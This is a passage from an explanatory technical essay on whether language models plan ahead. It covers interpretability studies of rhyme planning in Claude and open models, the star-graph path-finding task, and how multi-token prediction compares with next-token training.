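The small benefit of pre-caching measured in GPT-2 is an average over ordinary text, most of which needs little preparation. Rhyming verse needs more, because the last word of a couplet has to rhyme with a word in the first line and the words before it have to lead up to it naturally. A model could write the second line without regard to the rhyme and find a suitable word at the end, which researchers call improvisation, or it could choose candidate words first and write towards them. Next-token training permits either strategy, so rhymes are a convenient test of how much a model plans ahead without a special training objective.

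### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation and breaks it down into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise.

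An active feature may have no effect on the output, so the researchers intervened on these. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the last word changed again, but only if they intervened at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

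The rest of the line often changed as well. After a first line about moonlight, the model normally wrote about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model does not always plan ahead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the hidden state at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions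 back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the newline. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The descriptions can contain false details, so the change in the rhyme is better evidence of planning than the wording of the description.

### What counts as a plan

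Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to produce a context that suits that word or concept. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets only the first condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

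They studied five Qwen3 models, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest test required planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, doing so in more than 80 percent of cases. Multiplying the activity of the "accountant" features by five fixed many of the middle-sized models' errors, which suggests that they had a weak version of the same mechanism. In a similar test with numbers, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb.

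Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The researchers collected 985 first lines and traced how the models chose rhymes for them. The larger models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal a line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The models then copied information about the rhyme's sound from there and used it to choose the last word.

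Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the largest normally rhymes about 60 percent of the time. This is forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and had the model fill it in with the intervention still active. The earlier words in these lines had changed, but the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after them than after the words of the original line.

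A few couplets did show planning over short distances. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in children's stories, only about 10 percent of the largest model's texts were coherent, contained the feature's word and had adapted to it.

### What the line break contains

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for plans at the newline in Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the word the model would end the second line with. For each model, they compared a probe at the newline with one at the first token of the new line. If information about the rhyme is concentrated at the newline, the newline probe should do better.

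The accuracy gap at the layer where it was largest grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not distinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The rhyme was on average about eight tokens past the newline. On general text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so the rhyme results don't just reflect something true of all text.

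They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the hidden state at one token from the second run into the first. If the model relies on that hidden state for the rhyme, it should now rhyme with "fear". The figures below give the percentage of completions that switched when they copied the hidden states at all layers.

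| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, patching the rhyme word stopped having an effect around layer 30 and patching the newline started to have one, which peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, accounted for about 90 percent of that effect. The 63 percent estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent, but no other model showed an effect close to that size. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

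The results for the rhyme word are weaker evidence of planning than they look. Replacing everything the model computed at "fright" with what it computed at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that did no planning and used the first line only when choosing the rhyme word would also switch rhymes.

Small models do not seem to keep a usable plan at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word at the newline made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The injected features evidently promoted saying the word immediately rather than later. Copying the newline's entire hidden state from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with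 4 without the intervention. Jacopin regards this as a limit on the Claude result's scope, not a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the features came from a different search method.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with the original carrot prompt. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule. Whether a model plans therefore depends on the task as well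 as the model, and finding no plans in couplets does not show that a model never plans in other tasks.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, although the signs were weaker in small models. They averaged a model's hidden states over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's finding.

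The stronger evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues had each model write a second line, then removed its last word and deleted the first line, so the model could no longer see the word it was meant to rhyme with. When the model completed the line again, the new ending belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. This happened in every model, so the earlier words of the line had made that rhyme more likely. A shared topic could explain part of this. For example, a first line about night may lead to a second line about darkness, which "light" would naturally end. But when the researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme as it wrote the second line, the words favoured that rhyme about as strongly, which is harder to explain by the topic of the first line.

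This appears to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who also tested Qwen3 and found no strong backward planning, but they used a different test. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight change in wording could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, so wording that helped only a little might have made no visible difference. They also intervened on features selected by a rule that missed many relevant ones, while the average difference used by Maar and colleagues captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of lines. Most likely, small models adapt their wording slightly to the coming rhyme, probably late in the line, and few open models do it strongly.

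Plans also differ in precision. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for individual words, but Maar and colleagues found it much easier to steer open models towards a family of rhymes than towards a particular word in it. Steering a model to choose "night" over "light", or the reverse, changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

Most of these models have had training beyond plain next-token prediction, so it is uncertain what the basic objective contributes. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, which have not had instruction tuning, but found more in the tuned versions. Nainani and colleagues concluded from their coding tasks that instruction tuning improves plans the base model already makes. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base Qwen3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing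 "is". Some planning therefore arises before instruction tuning, but the Claude results don't cleanly measure what next-token training produces by itself.

### Information a model has but does not use

In the largest Llama model that Ma and Rui tested, a probe can recover information about the rhyme at the newline, but replacing that information does not change the rhyme. A successful probe therefore does not establish that the model has a plan. The newline position may have attended to the rhyme word and copied some of its content, and later computation may not use the copy.

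Hanna and Ameisen found the same thing in prose. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they patched, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The models could write these sentences without a plan, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" fits many animals.

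*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines the mechanism in a simpler setting, models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, its distance from others in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the depth and distance information from the hidden states had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

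According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), probes can nevertheless use the hidden states of four models to predict broad attributes of story events that have not yet begun, such as whether an event is social. The predictions beat a baseline based on overall frequencies for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma, though few stories were long enough to test the greatest distances. Breadcrumbs could produce this result. Recognising a quarrel between two friends helps a model predict the next word, and the same information can help a probe guess that another social event will follow.

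### Which kind of myopia the rhymes test

The interventions on Claude show that a model can compute something about a word several tokens ahead and use it to write the words in between, so next-token training does not guarantee a cognitively myopic model. The evidence for such long-range plans in open models is much weaker.

None of the rhyme studies measured whether preparing the rhyme made any earlier prediction worse, so they don't test for prediction myopia. Backward planning may even improve those earlier predictions. If poets choose their words to lead up to a rhyme, a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words more accurately. The plan would then be useful from the first word of the line, so it need not involve any pre-caching.

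Writing towards a rhyme looks more like a violation of consequence-blindness, since the model seems to choose "like" in order to reach "rabbit". But a predictor with no interest in the outcome would behave in the same way. It can calculate the probability of the next word by considering each possible ending:

p(word | first line) = Σ p(ending | first line) × p(word | first line, ending)

Suppose "rabbit" has a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3, and "like" comes next in 60 percent of lines that end in "rabbit" and 10 percent of those that end in "habit". The correct probability for "like" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If an experimenter suppresses "rabbit", the probability of "like" falls to 0.10. The predicted ending affects the earlier word because endings affect earlier words in the poems the model learned from, and the calculation gives no extra weight to words that make the rhyme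 easier. To show that a model was not consequence-blind, an experiment would have to find that it chose such words more often than the poets did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because a model that generates its own text has to continue from a wrong article, while teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the model failed to predict it.

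## Multi-token prediction on path-finding puzzles

It is hard to tell from a rhyme how far ahead a model planned, because many different lines would fit. A puzzle with a single correct answer is easier to judge. Much of the research on planning and training objectives uses one that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced to show that next-token training can fail to find a good predictor even when one exists. Models trained with multi-token prediction (MTP), which also learn to predict tokens two or more places ahead, often solve the same puzzle. Researchers disagree about why, since several have also got next-token models to solve it.

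### The star graph task

A star graph has a centre from which several arms of equal length extend, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives the list of connections, the centre and the last node of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

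```
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model receives the nine connections as a list in random order, not as this picture. For example, the list might be 5 10, 8 2, 4 9, 2 7, 10 6, 4 5, 1 3, 4 8, 9 1. The question, 4 7, follows the list, and the correct answer is 4 8 2 7. The node numbers change at random from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to learn a general method.

The only hard step is the first, where the model has to choose 8 over 9 and 5. The three connections that leave the centre don't show which one leads to 7. After that, every node has exactly one outgoing connection. A solver could follow all three arms outwards to see which one reaches 7, but it is easier to start at 7 and work backwards, because only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2. The model must write the path from the centre outwards, so it has to trace the whole arm internally before it writes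 the first node after the centre.

### Why next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a randomly initialised 12-layer transformer, a pretrained 36-layer GPT-2, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each training run used 200,000 puzzles of one size, and the test puzzles were the same size. On puzzles with two arms of five nodes (counting the centre), the models got 48.5 to 49.8 percent of the paths right. With five arms they got 19 to 20 percent, and with ten arms 8 to 10 percent. A model that picked an arm at random and then followed it correctly would score about the same.

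Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. When the model has to predict the 2 in the example, its input already contains the true 8, so it only needs to find the connection 8 2 and copy the second number. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The model learns the copying rule quickly, after which the loss on the later nodes drops to almost nothing and those nodes stop providing a useful gradient. Only the loss on the first node after the centre still trains the model to trace the arm backwards.

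That one node gives very little guidance. Suppose that tracing an arm takes l steps and that the network could learn any of C operations at each step. Of the Cˡ possible combinations, any with even one wrong operation ends at an arbitrary node. A procedure that is almost right therefore scores no better than one that is entirely wrong, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds that, once a model has perfected the copying, finding the right arm is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a model that uses all but one of the bits still has to guess.

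Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation in three ways. They gave the trained models a randomly chosen first node, and on graphs with up to ten arms the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whichever end the question had asked for. They also trained models to write the path in reverse, which makes every node a simple lookup from the one before, and accuracy rose above 96 percent on the same graphs. When they trained GPT-2 to predict only the hard node, without the rest of the path, it still guessed. The hard node is therefore difficult to learn on its own, and copying does harm only indirectly, by using up the training signal from the other nodes that could have helped.

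### Training without the true path

Their remedy, teacherless training, keeps the targets but replaces the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens. For an answer r₁, …, r_L, the loss is

−Σ log p(rᵢ | puzzle, dummy, …, dummy)

The model now has to predict 8, 2 and 7 without seeing any of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it first learns the node next to the end, which takes a single lookup, and then uses that node to find the one before it. In their learning curves, accuracy rose earlier for nodes near the end of the path, which is consistent with this explanation.

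The pretrained GPT-2 solved four of the six graph sizes this way, with accuracies of 97.8 to 99.9 percent, and scored zero on the graphs with twenty arms or twenty-node arms. The small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models could not fit their training puzzles. Removing the true path evidently prevents copying, but it also removes the easy tokens and leaves a much harder problem. The model also reads dummy tokens instead of its own earlier outputs at test time, so it differs from an ordinary autoregressive model in both training and use.

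### Predicting several tokens from one position

MTP changes less. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, use a version in which k output layers, or heads, share one network. At each position the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on. If pₘ is the distribution from head m, the loss is

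L = −(1/T) × Σ (1/k) × Σ log pₘ(wₜ₊ₘ | w₁, …, wₜ)

where the first sum runs over positions t and the second over heads m = 1 to k. Setting k = 1 gives ordinary next-token prediction. Teacher forcing stays in place, so every head sees the true tokens up to position t, but no head sees the tokens between t and its target. The trained model generates text with the first head alone, exactly as a next-token model does.

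In the three-arm example, the second head has to predict 2 when the last visible node is the centre, 4. It can get 2 by one backward lookup from 7, but not by copying a connection from 4. The first head has to predict 8 at the same position, which takes one more backward lookup. The second head's task is therefore a shorter version of the hard step, and training on this task builds part of the computation that the first head needs.

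Huang and colleagues trained 16-million-parameter networks on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token models stayed at 50 percent accuracy no matter how many puzzles they trained on. Models with k = 2, which predict just one extra token, reached 100 percent with 500,000 puzzles.

To test whether MTP helps only by making copying less useful, Huang and colleagues designed a binary tree task in which every node before the end of the path has two outgoing connections. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the copying shortcut doesn't work. Next-token models began to learn on this task, and they improved with more data or parameters. MTP still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. Huang and colleagues caution that a graph of fixed shape allows a finite number of puzzles, which a large enough next-token model may memorise, so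 they consider the comparisons with limited data and capacity the meaningful ones.

They also tried two tasks without graphs. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must set each variable to true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

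| Tokens predicted (k) | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on Countdown is under five percentage points, and a second head made almost no difference. The gain on 3-SAT is very large, but the problems were small, with seven variables (128 possible assignments) and 45 clauses. The models had 5.3 million parameters and were trained on 50,000 problems. The result shows that MTP makes better use of limited data on such a task, but not how a next-token model would do with a thousand times as much data.

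MTP does not solve every star either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), MTP models with two or four heads failed on stars with five arms of five nodes after training on 300,000 puzzles, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved every test puzzle. Huang and colleagues solved stars of that size using three heads and a million training puzzles, so the amount of data may explain the difference. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that MTP failed on some stars, even with enough heads to reach the end node from the centre.

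### How the extra head teaches backward tracing

Huang and colleagues support their experiments with a proof about a very small case, a star with two arms of three nodes. Only one node lies between the centre and each end. Suppose the connections are 3 6, 3 7, 6 0 and 7 2, and the question asks for the path from 3 to 0. In the proof's format the end node comes just before the centre, so the input has ten positions:

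| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At position 10, the first head should predict the middle node (6) and the second head should predict the end node (0). A network with two attention layers can find the middle node.

In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it. Position 10 therefore retrieves 0, the end node. Position 6, which holds the 0 in the connection 6 0, retrieves node 6.

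In the second layer, the 0 that position 10 has retrieved matches the other places where 0 occurs, positions 6 and 9. Position 9 is only the question, and a negative weight rules it out. Position 10 therefore attends to position 6 and retrieves the node 6 that the first layer stored there, which means the network has traced the connection from 6 to 0 backwards.

Huang and colleagues then examine whether training finds these weights. In their simplified model, the second head reads the first layer's output directly, and the probability it gives to a node is position 10's total attention to the positions holding that node. Its target is the end node, which is always at position 9. Let w(d) be the first layer's score for attending d positions back, with all scores starting at zero. They show that the second head's loss raises w(1) relative to every other w(d) and that the gap grows without limit,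 so the first layer ends up attending only to the previous position. Because the same scores apply at every position, position 6 also learns to attend to position 5, although the second head only needed position 10 to attend to position 9.

The second head's gradient never passes through the second layer, which is still untrained. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. Once the first layer has converged, the first head can train the second layer on a much simpler problem, which is to match a node's number with the same number elsewhere and ignore position 9. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent solves this problem too.

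Without the second head, the first layer can learn only through the second. The untrained second layer attends equally to all ten positions, so the prediction is an average over everything the first layer has gathered. The quickest way to give the middle node more probability is therefore for the first layer to attend to positions where that node might occur. For position 10, the previous position always holds the end node, so the next-token gradient lowers w(1) and raises the other preferences. At position 9, attending one step back helps slightly, but the opposite effect at position 10 is more than six times as strong, so next-token training begins by moving away from the weights that would solve the puzzle.

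### What the proof assumes

The proof's most important simplification is that it attaches the second head to the first layer, which builds the decoupling into the architecture. In the networks that Huang and colleagues used for the star and tree experiments, all the heads read the final output of the shared network, so every head's gradient passes through every layer. The proof also makes the first layer's attention depend only on distance and fixes the output heads in advance. Its two layers learn one after the other, the first from the second head's loss alone, whereas real training updates everything at once.

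The result about next-token training covers only the gradient at the starting weights, so it does not rule out a next-token model finding the solution later in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected next-token models to solve paths of three nodes, because a single backward lookup from the end gives the answer. The reduced two-layer network failed at this size under next-token training, but the failure may be due more to the reduced network than to the objective.

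The proof also explains only how a network can learn the hard choice, not how it learns to write the whole path. After producing 6, the model should produce 0, but the solution in the proof outputs 6 again. The proof represents this step by replacing the centre at position 10 with 6. The first layer still attends to position 9 and retrieves 0, and the second layer still traces 0 back to 6. As the attention sharpens, the loss on this step grows while its gradient shrinks towards zero, so training can hardly correct the error. The paper's claim that the total loss of this solution approaches zero cannot be true if the total includes this step.

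A test by Huang and colleagues on a standard transformer makes the mechanism more plausible. They trained networks with eight layers and 25 million parameters on a million stars with five arms of five nodes. The next-token model got 97 percent of its training puzzles right but only 20 percent of the test puzzles, so it had memorised the training set and was guessing on new puzzles. The model with three heads scored 100 percent on both. When predicting the hard node, the next-token model attended mainly to the centre, in layers 7 and 8. The three-head model attended mainly to the end node, in layers 3 and 4, even though the end node no longer came directly before the position making the prediction. This fits the first half of the proposed mechanism, but attention maps alone don't show that the later layers trace the connections backwards, and Huang and colleagues did not intervene on the attention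 to check.

### Next-token models that solve the task

Several researchers have since shown that next-token training can succeed on star graphs if something else about the training changes. Frydenlund began by writing a solution for shuffled connections in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. This proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the failure must come from learning.

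In Frydenlund's first experiments, next-token models learned the task when each arm's connections were listed together in order and only the arms changed places. When the question came before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded at every size from two to five arms. When it came after the graph, success fell to 36 percent of runs for three arms and 9 percent for four or five. This is weak evidence of planning. With the arms intact, the node the model needs is always a fixed distance before the end node in the list, so the model can find it by position without tracing a path.

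Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the connections shuffled and produced much stronger evidence. These experiments used small eight-layer transformers and up to 100 million freshly generated puzzles. The unmodified task still defeated them, even on a graph with only nine nodes. With teacher forcing and the next-token loss still in place, each of the following changes made it learnable on small graphs:

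- Hiding some of the true path in the model's input during training, or replacing some of its nodes with random ones.
- Asking for the arm that contains a given node, where that node can be anywhere along the arm instead of always at the end.
- Mixing arms of different lengths in the training data.
- Training on graphs whose arms branch, then testing on ordinary stars.

Frydenlund argues that all of these break the hard step into smaller ones. If the question names a node two places from the centre, the model can find the answer with one backward lookup. A node three places away takes two lookups, and the model can reuse the one it has already learned. The models learned the task even when only the named node or the arm length varied, which leaves the copying shortcut available. Preventing copying is therefore unnecessary if the training data contain easier versions of the task. The explanation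 also applies to MTP, whose extra heads provide such versions at every position, and it is consistent with the binary tree result, where MTP kept an advantage after the shortcut was gone.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on whether the difficulty has much to do with planning. Before writing the path, the model had to list the first node of every arm together with that arm's end node, which requires no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify and sort the first nodes and the end nodes, but could not match each first node to its end node. The hard part seems to be joining connections into a chain, which a model would have to learn whether or not it needed to look ahead.

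Each of these methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and success often varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. Varying the named node worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment (a fixed training set and the question after the graph), so a researcher who tried it once could easily have concluded that it does not work.

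Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) made a simpler change in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They computed the loss on the graph description as well as the answer, as in ordinary pretraining, where every token of a text is a target. Earlier experiments had computed it only on the answer. They generated new puzzles throughout training, up to 50 million per run. Ordinary autoregressive transformers trained this way exceeded 95 percent accuracy in most settings, whereas models trained on the same number of puzzles with the loss on the answer alone failed to converge.

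It is unclear why predicting a randomly shuffled list should help. Most nodes appear in two connections, so a model can predict the list better if it tracks which nodes still have a connection to come, and this may teach it to link connections. The training curves are consistent with the model learning this gradually. Accuracy jumped to an intermediate level, stayed there for a long time, then jumped again to near perfect. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as the model learning single connections and the second as the model learning to chain them. The model still needed a great deal of data to succeed, far more puzzles than diffusion models needed.

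The failure also depends on the graph being in the prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that models that had memorised the connections of one fixed star graph in their weights could find paths that had not appeared in their training. The paper still describes the original task as a minimal example of next-token training going wrong, and attributes the failure to optimisation.

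### The kind of myopia that changed

MTP reduced cognitive myopia in these experiments. A next-token model that guesses an arm has computed nothing useful about where the path leads, while a model that chooses the right arm must have used the end node to do so. But the second model also has a lower next-token loss. Guessing gives a first-step loss of one bit with two arms and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, with five, while a model that traces the arm backwards has zero loss at every step. The best solution under next-token training was therefore already far-sighted, as the chain-rule defence implies. MTP made that solution learnable with the data and network sizes in these experiments, and varied arm lengths or a loss on the graph description could do the same without extra heads.

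The puzzles are weak evidence about prediction myopia, because looking ahead on them improves next-token prediction, so the model doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on the next token. MTP could still encourage that sacrifice on other tasks. With k heads, only 1/k of the loss comes from the next token, so a network short of capacity may improve the other heads' predictions by making the first head's worse. In a separate comparison, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that extra token-level objectives made next-token prediction significantly worse.

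MTP did not change consequence-blindness. The targets are still fixed in advance, as in the two-token language, and this now holds for every head. A model trained with MTP would therefore gain nothing by choosing an arm because it was easier to follow.

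## Multi-token prediction in general language pretraining

A star graph puzzle contains one hard token, and a model has to look far ahead to predict it correctly. Ordinary text has a few such tokens among many that depend mainly on the words just before them. Multi-token prediction (MTP) may therefore help less on ordinary text, and any harm to next-token accuracy matters more. Developers of large models have still adopted MTP, both to improve the models and to speed up text generation.

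### Parallel heads on code and prose

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) argues for using MTP in large-scale pretraining. As in the star graph experiments, the model has parallel heads on a shared network, the trunk. Each head is a single transformer layer.

They trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on computer code and tested them on writing short programs. MTP models did worse than next-token models at small sizes and better at large ones. At 13 billion parameters, the MTP model solved 17 percent more problems on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and 12 percent more on HumanEval, a similar benchmark. The set-up may explain part of the deficit at small sizes. To keep the parameter count equal, the researchers removed one trunk layer for each extra head, so a four-token model predicts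 the next token with three fewer layers than the next-token model, and three layers are a larger share of a small network.

Predicting four tokens usually worked best. The table gives the percentage of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt after training on 200 billion tokens of code.

| Tokens predicted (n) | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 30.0 | 22.8 |
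| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

With a trillion training tokens (four passes through the data), the four-token model's lead on MBPP shrank to 2.4 points and its lead on HumanEval disappeared. The largest gain came in models that read text one byte at a time, where predicting eight bytes instead of one raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 percent. Eight bytes of this code correspond to about three ordinary tokens, while the next byte is often just the next letter of a half-finished word.

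The results on prose were mixed. On six standard benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice, a two-token model matched the next-token model and a four-token model did worse. Both multi-token models wrote better summaries than the next-token model after fine-tuning, though their lead shrank with more training data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but did worse than it after 500 billion.

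Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories, then tested them on stories whose characters had made-up names two tokens long. When a name reappears, a model can predict its second token by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Training models to predict the next two tokens greatly improved this skill in models of up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. The researchers suggest that the extra head helps a model learn to move information between positions, and that next-token training is enough once the model can do so. The star graph results were similar, in that MTP made it easier to learn a computation that the next-token loss also rewards.

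### Choice points

Gloeckle and colleagues tentatively attribute the gains to the extra weight that multi-token prediction gives to choice points, their term for tokens that determine much of what follows. Other tokens are matters of style or follow automatically. In the sequence 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, for example, only the step from 5 to A is hard to predict. Under three-token prediction, six terms of the loss depend on that step: A predicted from 3, 4 and 5, B predicted from 4 and 5, and C predicted from 5. An ordinary token counts three times, once for each head. With n heads, a choice point has a weight of n(n + 1)/2 and an ordinary token a weight of n, so four-token prediction gives choice points 2.5 times the weight of other tokens.

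The first head still predicts A only once, from 5, so it does not receive this extra weight. The weight affects the first head's prediction only if the features that help the other heads also help the first. By the argument from proper scores, a network with unlimited capacity would learn the same next-token predictions whatever the weights, so the weighting can only affect what a limited network learns, or what it learns first. Predicting a choice point more accurately also gives a model no more incentive to influence the choice.

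### Two heads in the two-token language

In the two-token language, A opens 40 percent of texts and always precedes x, while w, x, y and z are equally likely after B. Suppose that two parallel heads must predict both tokens before seeing either. The first head learns to give A a probability of 0.4. The second head doesn't know which first token to assume, so it learns the overall frequency of x, which is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. If the first head gives A the probability q and the second gives x the probability r, with the rest shared equally among w, y and z, the expected loss in bits is

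−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q) − 0.55 log r − 0.45 log((1 − r)/3)

No term contains both q and r, so the first head has no more reason to favour A than it had under next-token training.

Parallel heads do create a problem if a program samples from both of them independently. The conditional-independence assumption behind this design, which Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) write out in *AdaMTP*, multiplies the separate probabilities together:

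| Text | Frequency in the data | Frequency with independent heads |
|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| A, then w, y or z | 0 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 |
| B x | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| B, then w, y or z | 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |

The heads would therefore produce A followed by something other than x 18 percent of the time, although this never happens in the data. Both heads are as accurate as they can be, but neither represents the connection between the two tokens.

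The mutual information between the tokens, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is 0.51 bits here. It accounts for the difference between the second head's loss, 1.71 bits, and the 1.20 bits of a model that sees the first token. Gloeckle and colleagues use the same quantity in a second argument for MTP. If X is the first token and Y the second, the lowest possible total loss for two heads is

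H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 × I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

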